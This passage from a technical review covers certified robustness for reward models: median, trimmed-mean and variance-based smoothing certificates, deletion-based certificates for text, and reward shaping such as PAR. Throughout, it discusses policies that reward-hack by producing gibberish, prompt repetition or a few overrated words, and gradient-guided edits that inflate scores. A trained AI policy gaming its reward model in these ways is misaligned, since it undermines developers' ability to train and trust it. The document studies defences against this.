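Chiang and colleagues replace the mean with the median. For any shift of length at most R, the new median lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the original noisy outputs. These are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles at R = σ/2, and the 15.9th and 84.1st at R = σ.

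The proof applies the overlap bound to the outcome that the output is at most v, where v is the 69.1st percentile of the outputs on noisy copies of x. This outcome has probability 0.691. After a shift of σ/2, its probability is still at least Φ(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the median of the new outputs is at most v. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit.

If the noisy outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.4, the median stays between 1.8 and 2.2 at R = σ/2. The calculation doesn't use the model's highest possible output, and rare extreme outputs have little effect. If one copy in 100 scored 100 points instead of about 2, the mean would rise by almost one point, but the median would barely move.

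The exact percentiles are unknown, so the method estimates them conservatively from a sample. For any model, the number of sampled outputs below a given percentile follows a binomial distribution. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 samples, σ = 0.25 and R = 0.36, which requires the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The 92.5th percentile should be near the 1,850th output in ascending order. To be 99.999 percent sure of not underestimating it, the method must use roughly the 1,900th.

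They tested median smoothing on object detectors, which return the corner coordinates of a box around each object. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on clean images from 48.7 to 32.0 percent, and its certified average precision was only 4.2 percent. Without a denoising network to clean each noisy copy first, the clean figure was 9.5 percent and the certified figure was 0.4 percent.

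These numbers probably understate what median smoothing can do for a single score. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, and the method has to match them across noisy copies before it can take a median. Two detectors that were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing had certified figures below 2 percent. The certificate was probably also loose, because an attack within the certified radius reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1 percent. But that attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy samples, so a stronger one might have reduced the share further.

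### Accepted ranges and trimmed means

A developer may care less about how far an output moves than about whether it stays acceptable. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose an accepted range of outputs and a required probability P. If a noisy output falls in the range with probability at least p, then it still does so with probability P after any shift up to

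R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and P = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × (2.33 − 1.28), or about 0.52. It falls to zero if p is no higher than P.

This formula applies to a single noisy output. For the mean of many outputs, Rekavandi and colleagues assume that the outputs have known limits. Without limits, one extreme output can move the mean outside any range. If the limits are loose, averaging can give a smaller certified radius than a single noisy output.

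A trimmed mean reduces this risk. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues sort the n outputs, discard a fraction α from each end and average the rest. This is the ordinary mean when α = 0 and becomes the median as α approaches one half.

If no more than αn outputs fall outside the accepted range, trimming removes any that are too high or too low, and the mean of the rest must be acceptable. The binomial distribution gives the probability that no more than αn outputs fall outside the range. Suppose each of 50 outputs is acceptable with probability 0.9. The guaranteed probability for the trimmed mean is 0.94 with α = 0.15 and 0.99 with α = 0.2. With no trimming it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, because a single bad output could be arbitrarily large. In this example, α has to be at least 0.136 for the trimmed mean to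 have a better guarantee than a single noisy output.

Trimming also increases the certified radius, because each output no longer needs to be acceptable with probability P. With 500 outputs, α = 0.49 and P = 0.9, it is enough for each output to be acceptable about 54 percent of the time. Replacing P with 0.54 in the radius formula raises the radius in the earlier example from 0.52 to about 1.12.

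All these radii limit the Euclidean length of the attacker's change to the input. If the attacker may instead change each coordinate of the input by up to a fixed amount (an L∞ budget), the formula of Rekavandi and colleagues divides the radius by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For an image of 784 pixels, the radius becomes 28 times smaller.

### Where to centre the certificate

The trimmed-mean method sets its accepted range around f(x), the original model's output on the clean input. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) object that a deployed system would return the smoothed output, which can differ from f(x).

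Suppose f(x) is 3.0, but nearly all the noisy outputs lie between 1.9 and 2.1. If the accepted range is 0.5 on either side of f(x), it contains almost none of them, so the certified radius is zero even though the smoothed output is very stable. The smoothed output can also move by more than 0.5 without breaking the guarantee, because an attack could move it from the bottom of the accepted range to the top, a change of 1.0.

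According to Zhang and Frank, centring the range on the smoothed output invalidates the proof, because the centre becomes random and is no longer independent of the outputs that the method counts. Estimating the centre from a separate batch of noisy copies could probably restore independence, but the certificate would then refer to an estimate of the smoothed output instead of its exact value. Cohen and colleagues do something similar for classifiers, using one batch to guess the category and another to estimate its probability.

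Median smoothing doesn't have this problem, because its two percentiles surround the smoothed output itself. Zhang and Frank obtain the same kind of guarantee for the mean.

### A certificate from the variance

Zhang and Frank's simplest certificate requires the smoothed output g to move by no more than a tolerance ε. It replaces the output limits l and u with C, the variance of the model's outputs on noisy copies of x.

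Let L be the probability density of a noisy input under noise centred on x + δ, divided by its density under noise centred on x. Weighting each noisy copy of x by L turns an average around x into an average around x + δ. The change in the smoothed output is therefore

g(x + δ) − g(x) = average of (f − g(x)) · (L − 1)

where the average is over noisy copies of x. Subtracting g(x) makes no difference, because L − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most √C times the square root of the average of (L − 1)². For normal noise, that average equals exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1, so

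|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √(C · (exp(R²/σ²) − 1))

Setting the right side equal to ε and solving for R gives

R = σ · √(log(1 + ε²/C))

With σ = 0.5, C = 1 and ε = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × √(log 1.25), or about 0.24. If the noisy outputs varied less, with C = 0.04, the radius would be 0.70.

The Rényi bound on a policy's average error uses the same inequality, applied to a shift in the policy's distribution of responses. Here the distribution of noisy inputs shifts instead, and R²/σ² takes the place of the Rényi divergence.

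More noise doesn't always increase the radius. The formula contains σ as a factor, but a higher σ usually spreads the outputs more, which raises C.

### Using the slope and the output limits

The variance alone cannot distinguish a steady slope from irregular variation. Zhang and Frank therefore add G, the gradient of the smoothed output at x. A steady slope accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance and can move the output by at most R‖G‖. The remaining variance has no overall slope at x, so its effect is smaller for short shifts. Together, the two parts can move the output by at most

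√(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R‖G‖

For small R, the first term grows with R² and the second grows linearly with R. A numerical search finds the R at which the sum reaches ε. In the example with a radius of 0.24, knowing that the smoothed output has a gradient of length 0.5 raises the radius to about 0.34. If the smoothed output is flat at x, the radius is 0.40.

The same noisy outputs are enough to estimate G without the model's weights. The estimate is the average of each noise vector times the output it produced, divided by σ². The certificate needs only the gradient's length, which is much easier to estimate than its direction when there are many inputs.

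Known output limits tighten the bound further. Without them, the worst possible model's output grows exponentially in the direction of the attack, but limits of −M and M stop that growth. The calculation then also needs the mean, because a mean close to M leaves less room for the output to rise. The bound then has no closed formula, but Zhang and Frank prove that the worst model varies only along the gradient. This reduces a problem with hundreds of inputs to one with a single input, which a computer can solve in under a second.

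### Rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with trimmed smoothing on a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. They used 100 test images and a tolerance of 10 degrees. With the best noise level for each method, the mean certified radius was 0.210 for their full certificate and 0.120 for trimmed smoothing. The improvement depended on the gradient, without which their certificate reached only 0.090. A radius of 0.21 covers an attack that changes one pixel by 21 percent of its range, or all 784 pixels by about 0.75 percent each.

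The second test used a pretrained model that estimates age from a photograph, with 100 faces and a tolerance of six years. The mean radii were 2.152 for the full certificate, 1.651 without the gradient and 0.817 for trimmed smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 faces. The full certificate was larger on 76 faces and smaller on the other 24.

The comparison depends heavily on the noise level, as this table of mean radii shows.

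| Noise σ | Digits, full certificate | Digits, trimmed | Faces, full certificate | Faces, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.078 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.239 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 0.617 | 0.147 |
| 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 1.520 | 0.526 |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 0.000 | 2.152 | 0.817 |

The digit results for the full certificate are at 95 percent confidence here, which is why the last one is slightly below 0.210. Trimmed smoothing did better on the digits at the lowest noise level. The full certificate's advantage is that it remains useful when the noise is strong.

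Choosing the noise level by radius alone can lead to a stable but inaccurate model. On the digits, the smoothed model stayed accurate. At a radius of 0.15, 95 of the 100 images had a certificate and a prediction within 10 degrees of the truth, compared with 39 for trimmed smoothing. On the faces, stronger noise made the age estimates worse. The original model was already wrong by 6.7 years on average, more than the six-year tolerance, so many of the certified age estimates are stable but inaccurate.

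The two methods also use the 90 percent setting differently. In trimmed smoothing, it is the probability that the trimmed mean, which varies with the noise, falls in the accepted range. For Zhang and Frank, it is the confidence that their estimates of the variance and gradient are good enough for the certificate to hold. They didn't compare their certificate with Chiang and colleagues' percentile bound, which is also centred on the smoothed output and would be a more direct comparison.

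### The gap between certificates and attacks

A certified radius may be much smaller than the true one. To measure the difference, Zhang and Frank used projected gradient descent to look for the smallest perturbation that moved the smoothed angle by more than 10 degrees. For 82 of the 100 digits, with σ = 0.5, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the radius found by attack averaged 0.504. The ratio of the attack radius to the certified radius, computed for each digit, averaged 3.41.

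For the other 18 digits, the attack found no harmful perturbation up to its search limit of 5.0. Zhang and Frank left these out of the ratio, so the average gap across all 100 images is larger than 3.41. The attack may account for part of any gap, because a search that misses the smallest harmful perturbation overestimates the true radius.

On two images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at only 39 percent of it. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and two failures in 100 are consistent with 95 percent confidence. The failures may also have arisen partly because the attack averages angles around a circle, so that 175 and −175 degrees average to 180, while the certificate treats angles as ordinary numbers.

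Zhang and Frank's confidence levels rely on a large-sample approximation that treats the estimated variance and gradient as normally distributed. They acknowledge that the levels are not exact but find that the approximation works well with 10,000 samples. With that many samples, the certified radius for one digit was within 5 percent of its large-sample value. Chiang and colleagues' percentile bounds are exact for any number of samples because computing them only requires counting outputs.

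Rare extreme outputs could make this approximation inaccurate. Suppose the noisy outputs have variance 0.04, except that one copy in 100,000 scores 100 points higher. The true variance is then about 0.14, but 10,000 samples have a 90 percent chance of missing the extreme output. If they miss it, the simple variance formula with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5 would give a radius of 0.70 instead of 0.51.

### Samples, confidence and cost

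Certifying a large radius takes many samples, even for a perfectly stable model. If all n noisy outputs are acceptable, the true probability of an acceptable output could still be slightly below 1. Its lower limit at 99.9 percent confidence is 0.001^(1/n). The classifier formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives a maximum certified radius of 1.5σ for 100 samples, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000.

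Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, while an ordinary smoothed prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. Zhang and Frank's certificates took 5 to 10 seconds each with 10,000 samples, for a digit network with only about 50,000 parameters. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes prediction and certification time as the main weakness of the approach. Scoring a million responses during training, with 2,000 noisy copies of each, would need two billion evaluations of the reward model.

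The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so at 99.9 percent, up to about 1,000 of a million certificates could be wrong. Being 99.9 percent confident in all of them at once requires lowering each one's failure probability to one in a billion. With 100,000 samples, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

Selection can undermine the stated confidence level, which holds for an input chosen before the noise is drawn. An optimiser that draws noise for many inputs and keeps those with the best results will tend to keep inputs whose samples were misleading. Drawing fresh noise restores the stated confidence for each selected input.

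### Smoothing predicted paths

Smoothing can also help without a certificate. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests it on models that predict where another vehicle will go. The attacker deviates from normal driving by up to a metre to mislead the model. The defence averages just 20 predictions, each made after adding noise either to the vehicle's recorded positions or to the control inputs, such as acceleration, that produced them.

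The table gives the average error in metres for two models on recorded traffic at German roundabouts.

| Model | Smoothing | No attack | Attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++ | Positions, σ = 0.25 m | 0.34 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++ | Controls, σ = 1 m | 0.79 | 10.09 |
| Trajectron++ | Controls, σ = 0.25 m, also in training | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT | None | 0.54 | 0.75 |
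| ADAPT | Positions, σ = 0.25 m | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| ADAPT | Controls, σ = 0.25 m | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The best settings reduced the damage considerably, but the wrong kind or amount of noise made the predictions worse than no defence. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. That is true of ADAPT with control noise, but the error of Trajectron++ roughly tripled. The attack was designed for predictors without smoothing, and an attacker who optimised against the average of noisy predictions might do more damage. Schumann and colleagues leave certificates for these models to future work.

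Results on simpler models are similarly mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) applies trimmed smoothing to a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks. The idealised model's error under attack grows as training continues. Smoothing kept that error stable on artificial data with one input variable, but performed poorly on artificial data with many input variables and on real data.

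Averaging also fails when the noisy outputs form separate groups. A car at a junction may turn at once or wait, and the average of the two predictions is a path that no driver would take. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the noisy predictions into clusters, computes a trimmed mean within each, and returns one of these means at random, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size. The certificate gives a minimum probability that the result lies in one of several regions. On driving simulator data, the distribution of predictions was on average 27 percent closer to the true one than with ordinary trimmed smoothing.

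A single score can split in the same way. Suppose half of the noisy scores are close to 1 and half are close to 5. At R = σ/2, the median's certificate allows it to move the full 4 points. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4, so the variance certificate limits the mean's movement to about 1.1 points. The mean is more stable here, but the original model almost never gives a score of 3.

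## What a certificate could guarantee for a text reward model

No published certificate appears to bound how far edits to a response can move a language reward model's score. Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size, so the main obstacle is the type of input. The smoothing proofs described so far assume that normally distributed noise is added to lists of numbers, such as pixel values, but a response is a sequence of words.

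Ono and colleagues have done the closest work on reward models. They start from the same theory of certified radii, but their radius covers changes to the weights of the reward model's last layer, not changes to the text. *CROP* (2021) certifies a "cumulative reward", but this is the total reward that a reinforcement learning agent collects while an attacker disturbs the states it observes.

The best available evidence comes from text classifiers, which several groups have certified against changes to a few words. A smoothed classifier outputs a probability, which is a score between 0 and 1, so much of the mathematics also applies to reward models.

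### Noise on embeddings or on words

One option is to add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings and use the existing formulas. The noisy vectors match no real text. The proof still holds, but much of the certified region consists of inputs that no attacker could submit. The certificate covers a word swap only if its radius exceeds the distance between the two words' embeddings.

Insertions are harder still to certify against, because one extra word at the start of a response shifts every later token by one position and can make the total Euclidean distance large. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) found in *CERT-ED* that Text-CRS, an earlier method that certifies against reordering and embedding changes, guarantees nothing against general word edits once a text has more than two words.

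The alternative is to randomly change the words themselves. The attacker's budget is then usually measured as an edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

Masking hides random words and leaves the rest in place. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) uses it to certify a language model against replacing words with any other words, not just synonyms. But masking certificates don't hold if even one word is inserted. Certificates based on random deletion cover substitutions, insertions and deletions. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced random deletion for detecting malware, and CERT-ED extended it to text classification with any number of categories.

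### A certificate from random deletion

Suppose smoothing deletes each word of a text independently with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces one word of a response. If we apply the same random deletions to the original and altered responses, they remove the replaced word with probability 0.9. The remaining texts are then identical, so the model gives the same output for both. The probability of any particular output can therefore differ between the two responses by at most 0.1.

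The same argument works for an inserted or deleted word, which appears in only one of the texts. With k edits, the deletions remove every edited word with probability at least 0.9^k, so the probability of any output changes by at most

D = 1 − 0.9^k

Suppose a classifier chooses its top category on 95 percent of the shortened copies and the runner-up on 5 percent. The attack could lower the first figure by D and raise the second by D, so the prediction is safe if the gap between them, 0.9, exceeds 2D. 2D is 0.82 for five edits and 0.94 for six, so the certified radius is five words. Huang and colleagues use this rule when the attacker may make any kind of edit.

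The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the deletion rate limits the radius. The largest possible radius is 3 words when smoothing deletes 80 percent of words, 6 at 90 percent and 13 at 95 percent. A larger guarantee requires a model that can score a text well from fewer words.

The argument for median smoothing also applies to a reward model, with D as the limit on how far any probability can change. After the attack, the median score must lie between the (50 − 100D)th and (50 + 100D)th percentiles of the original scores. These are the 40th and 60th percentiles for one edit, and roughly the 23rd and 77th for three. If the scores of the shortened copies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.8, the median can move by at most 0.2 after one edit, 0.4 after two and 0.6 after three.

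### How many words the certificates cover

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since long texts can lose more words and remain recognisable. An insertion or deletion changes the length, and so slightly changes the deletion rate for the whole text. The proof has to account for this too. The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on shortened texts.

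The table compares a fixed deletion rate of 90 percent with a rate tuned for each range of lengths. A wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, fixed rate | Mean radius, fixed rate | Accuracy, tuned rate | Mean radius, tuned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6% | 0.75 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
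| IMDB film reviews, good or bad | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5.03 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 4.94 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

The results depend strongly on the task, because a tenth of the words is enough to recognise spam but often not enough to recover a reviewer's exact rating. On the film reviews, raising the minimum deletion rate from 50 to 95 percent increased the mean radius from 0.34 to 4.26 words and cut accuracy from 94.6 to 85.3 percent. A reward model has to judge whether an argument follows or a calculation is right, which probably depends on detail even more than a film rating does, so it may lose more accuracy than any of these classifiers.

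An average can also hide how quickly the guarantee weakens as the number of edits grows. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certified RoBERTa-base on news items of about 38 words. The model was certifiably correct on 84.7 percent of items with one edit, 60.3 percent with three and 14.5 percent with five.

Larger language models have certificates too. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average radius of 2.02 tokens for a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certified ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions, using 1,000 altered copies of each text. The mean radius was 3.51 words for news topics, 1.58 for short film reviews and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

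The ChatGPT-3.5 figures are less well supported than the deletion certificates. A language model first prunes each text to its most informative words, and the radius counts changes to the pruned text. An edit to the original could change which words are kept, and the radius doesn't cover that. Before counting the model's answers, the method also discards altered copies whose meaning falls outside the largest cluster. The basic proof assumes that every copy counts, but an attacked text might produce a different cluster.

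Longer reusable trigger phrases require more masking to guard against. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CR-UTP* that such a phrase can work if even one of its words remains visible, so masking must hide the whole phrase in more than half of the copies. This requires masking over 50 percent of words for a one-word trigger and 71 percent for a two-word trigger. By the same calculation, a 100-token trigger, as long as the one that fooled the smallest Skywork process reward model, would require masking 99.3 percent.

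Lou and colleagues also tested simply masking more words. When they raised the share of masked words from 30 to 80 percent, the success rate of trigger attacks fell by only about 6 percentage points, from roughly 96 percent, while accuracy fell by about 35 points. Prompts optimised for masked text, combined by voting, gave a better balance between robustness and accuracy.

### From score bounds to a safe ranking

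Best-of-n selection depends on the order of the scores, so the most useful guarantee concerns two responses at once. Suppose response A scores higher than response B, and each score can move by at most e. The worst attack lowers A's score by e and raises B's by e. A therefore stays ahead if

r(A) − e > r(B) + e, or r(A) − r(B) > 2e

Suppose two responses have smoothed scores of 2.3 and 1.2, with the spread of 0.8 assumed above. Two edits to each response can move each score by up to 0.4, which narrows the gap between them by at most 0.8. The gap is 1.1, so the order is guaranteed to hold. Three edits to each can close a gap of about 1.2, so the certificate no longer guarantees the order.

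If the attacker can edit only B, as in the editing attacks of Tamber and colleagues, the gap only has to exceed e instead of 2e. Five edits can raise B's score by at most 1.07, so A still scores higher.

The same rule covers best-of-n selection. If every score can move by at most e, the winner stays the same when it leads the runner-up by more than 2e, for any n. But the estimated bounds must all hold at once, so with 64 responses and an overall confidence of 95 percent, each bound may fail with a probability of only about 0.0008.

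When training computes advantages within groups of four responses, a response's own score has a weight of 3/4 in its advantage, and the other three scores have a combined weight of −3/4. If each score can move by at most e, the advantage can move by up to 1.5e, so its sign cannot change if its absolute value is greater than 1.5e.

Bounds on a single score are harder to use than bounds on the gap between two scores. A certificate might prove that A's score stays above 1.9, but that number is hard to interpret because the scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant. The constant cancels in the gap between A's and B's scores. With two edits to each response, the gap stays between 0.3 and 1.9, so the predicted share of people who prefer A stays between 57 and 87 percent.

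To keep this advantage, smoothing should delete words only from the response. Deleting words from the prompt could change the constant from one copy to the next, which would spread the scores out and increase e.

An attacker who can edit the prompt may shift the scores of both responses together. Bounding each score separately could make the ranking look less secure than it is, because the bounds would include that shared shift, so it would be better to certify the gap between the scores. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly studies the margin between an image classifier's two highest confidence scores.

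### Stable scores can be wrong

A certificate proves only that a score is stable, so a certified score can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always chooses the same category with probability 0.75. Every prediction it makes has a certificate, including the wrong ones. A reward model that scored every response 5 would be just as stable.

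Smoothing might still remove some of the errors that attacks have found. Cutting off the last eighth of TOMPA's gibberish removed most of its score, so random deletion would probably lower the score sharply too. But many errors would survive. If a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, deleting 90 percent of the words from every response still leaves the longer ones longer. Skywork 27B overrated responses that merely repeated the prompt, and a shortened copy would still consist of words from the prompt. The smoothed model could give these bad responses high scores with large certified radii.

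Stability can force a reward model to make errors, because a small edit sometimes changes the quality of a response a lot. For example, a certificate with a radius of one word covers inserting "not" into "this drug is safe during pregnancy". If the insertion lowers true quality by 3 points but the certificate limits the change in score to 0.4, the signed errors on the two versions differ by at least 2.6 points, so at least one error is 1.3 points or more in magnitude. In general, if true quality changes by q and the score changes by at most e, at least one of the two errors has a magnitude of (q − e)/2 or more.

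Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning of a text, and that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective. In *AdaptDel* they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Conversely, a faithful paraphrase may change most of the words and so fall outside the radius, although its score should stay the same.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* compares its certificates with a "Human Bound", an annotated estimate of how many tokens in a request can change before its meaning changes. The certified radii came relatively close to this bound. A radius of two tokens may therefore be small partly because changing only a few tokens can change the meaning, in which case a larger radius would be undesirable.

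One solution is to certify only against edits that people agree should not matter, such as swaps from an approved list of synonyms. The model can then score "safe" and "not safe" differently, but the guarantee covers only attacks that use those edits.

### A policy can leave the neighbourhood

A certificate covers the texts near one given response. For spam detection with the tuned deletion rate, the median certificate covers at least 5 × 10^72 texts. But the average text in that dataset has 228 words, and with the vocabulary of about 50,000 words that the researchers assume, there are roughly 10^1072 possible texts of that length.

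Known attacks already exceed these radii. Against a reward model without adversarial training, the gradient-guided swaps of Tamber and colleagues took an average of 94 steps to succeed. Some steps may change a token that an earlier step already changed, but a guarantee for six words doesn't cover most such attacks. Inserting one sentence of advertising can also add more than six words.

Policy training can produce entirely new answers, not just edits of existing ones. The one-sentence answers that exploited Qwen's process reward model differ from an honest solution in nearly every word, so a certificate around that solution doesn't cover them. A certificate around such an answer would only prove that similar answers also receive high scores.

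Certificates could still rule out one kind of reward hacking, in which a policy keeps its answer the same and adds a few words that the reward model overrates. If the policy rewrites the answer completely, only a uniform error bound or a direct check of quality limits the reward model's error on the new response.

Chaining certificates doesn't solve the problem, because the permitted score changes add up. If the score can change by 1.07 points for every five edits, a rewrite that takes 60 such steps could raise it by up to 64 points.

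### The cost of each certified score

The deletion certificates use 1,000 model evaluations to choose a category and 4,000 more to compute the radius. On one A100 graphics processor, this took Huang and colleagues about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds per text with the tuned rate. Deletion reduces the time because the model reads only the words that remain.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model is about 64 times as large as RoBERTa-base. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each response would take two to three minutes, and a million responses would take more than three years on one processor. Using more processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

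Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a faster substitute. They run the full certificate on a few hundred calibration texts, then use the results to choose a confidence threshold for a quick test that evaluates one noisy copy of a text. With this threshold, an attack flips the prediction and the test still approves the text in at most 5 percent of future cases, on average. Certification then takes one evaluation, although choosing the category still takes 50 more.

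On the news items, the quick test certified 43.6 percent as correct for two edits, compared with 75.2 percent for the full certificate. The quick test also covered only insertions, while the full certificate covered every kind of edit.

An average guarantee is a poor fit for policy training. It requires the original texts, before any attack, to come from the same distribution as the calibration texts, but training is meant to change the distribution of a policy's responses. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent inputs when the distribution shifts. With 200 responses and 2,000 reward model evaluations per response, each recalibration would take 400,000 evaluations. Even with recalibration, a policy could learn to produce the kinds of response on which the quick test fails.

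### Whether a certificate adds security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Researchers usually describe a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In deployment, nobody knows whether the input has already been attacked, so the radius is only the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. An adversarial example can also be certified, and the nearest different prediction may then be the correct one.

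They also argue that publishing certificates can help attackers, who can then skip searching inside the certified radius. An attacker may also use a kind of change that the certificate doesn't measure. They worry more about what they call "security theater", in which the word "guarantee" leads users to neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve robustness, but they think false confidence is likely to undermine the benefit, so partial protection may not be better than none. They do not measure how users respond to certificates, so this claim is plausible but not established. Their distinction between stability and correctness doesn't depend on this claim.

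Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a use of certificates that avoids some of these problems. Suppose an attacker can make at most three edits, and the text that arrives has a certified radius of at least three. The original text must then have had the same prediction. Cullen and colleagues agree that the guarantee holds in this case, so in practice the two groups disagree mainly about whether anyone knows how many edits the attacker can make.

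A company that grades submitted text might be able to state such an edit budget, for example if it already holds an earlier version of each document. A policy in training has no such budget, and its responses are not edited versions of an original.

According to Cullen and colleagues, the only reliable information certificates currently give users is that some inputs don't have one. For a reward model, a missing certificate could flag a response whose lead might depend on a few words, although it could also mean that the bound is loose. Developers would have to be careful about adding the certified radius to the reward, because deleting words from repetitive text changes it very little, so a policy rewarded for stability might learn to repeat itself.

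## Capping and reshaping the score

A score can be stable and still far too high, so another kind of defence limits how much a high score counts in training. Normalisation limits a reward model's output too loosely to help, so developers add their own limit between the reward model and the training algorithm. They either clip the score at a fixed level or pass it through a function that levels off. These methods, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classes as restraints on optimisation, do not correct the reward model's errors.

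### A sigmoid of the lead over a reference

The main study of these functions is by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They recommend a method called Preference As Reward (PAR), which replaces the score by

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Here y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt from the policy before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the predicted probability that a person prefers the new response to the reference. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten references.

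A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. A lead of 3 points gets 0.95, and a lead of 26 points, like that of TOMPA's gibberish over GPT-5, gets 0.999999999995. Reshaping cuts the gibberish's lead over the 3-point response from 23 points to less than 0.05, but the gibberish still scores higher, so training still pushes the model toward the worse response.

Whether capping reduces the reward for an overrated feature enough depends on the KL coefficient β, because the optimal policy multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(difference in reward / β). With β = 0.005, the value in the study's first experiments, a difference of 0.047 still multiplies the odds by about 13,000, enough to make the feature dominant if one response in 1,000 already has it. However, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds by at most exp(200) at this β, which is far too little to make a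 string with a log-probability of −1,340 likely, whereas a raw lead of 26 points would multiply them by exp(5,200). The cap therefore protects well against extremely unlikely text, including the rare, enormous errors of a heavy-tailed reward, but much less against modest errors on common kinds of response.

### Why the score needs a reference

Any function that levels off is sensitive to the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. In the earlier example, with scores near 2 on cooking questions and near 100 on legal ones, σ(r) is about 0.88 for a typical cooking answer and almost exactly 1 for every legal answer, good or bad. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the constant.

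Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, made this argument for an earlier function, log σ(r − r_ref). For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, and for harmlessness, at the score of a stock refusal. Suppose one response has a 99 percent chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9 percent. With β = 1, the raw scores multiply the odds in favour of the second by about 10, while the transformed scores multiply them by only 1.01.

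In their experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence. It also led the model to format fewer answers as lists and tell users to consult a professional less often, both of which the raw reward had encouraged. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse.

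Fu and colleagues likewise found that an uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR. A single reference response worked about as well as ten, so the extra computation is modest.

### Two principles for the shape

Fu and colleagues propose that the reward should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then leveling off gradually. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. It updates the policy using the advantage, which depends on how far the actual reward differs from the critic's prediction. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's regression problem harder, and that its errors then make policy updates erratic.

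The theory supporting PAR is weak, so the case for it rests on the experiments. One theorem limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With the study's γ of 0.999, that limit is one million. A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit, because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. According to another theorem, the sigmoid σ gives the lowest gradient variance of all smooth, strictly increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. This is false as stated, since 0.001 × σ is also such a function and gives a millionth of the variance.

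For the first principle, Fu and colleagues lowered a fixed ceiling on the reward and, separately, raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Each change reduced reward hacking. PAR reached a proxy reward similar to that of the run with the stronger KL penalty, but had a higher win rate.

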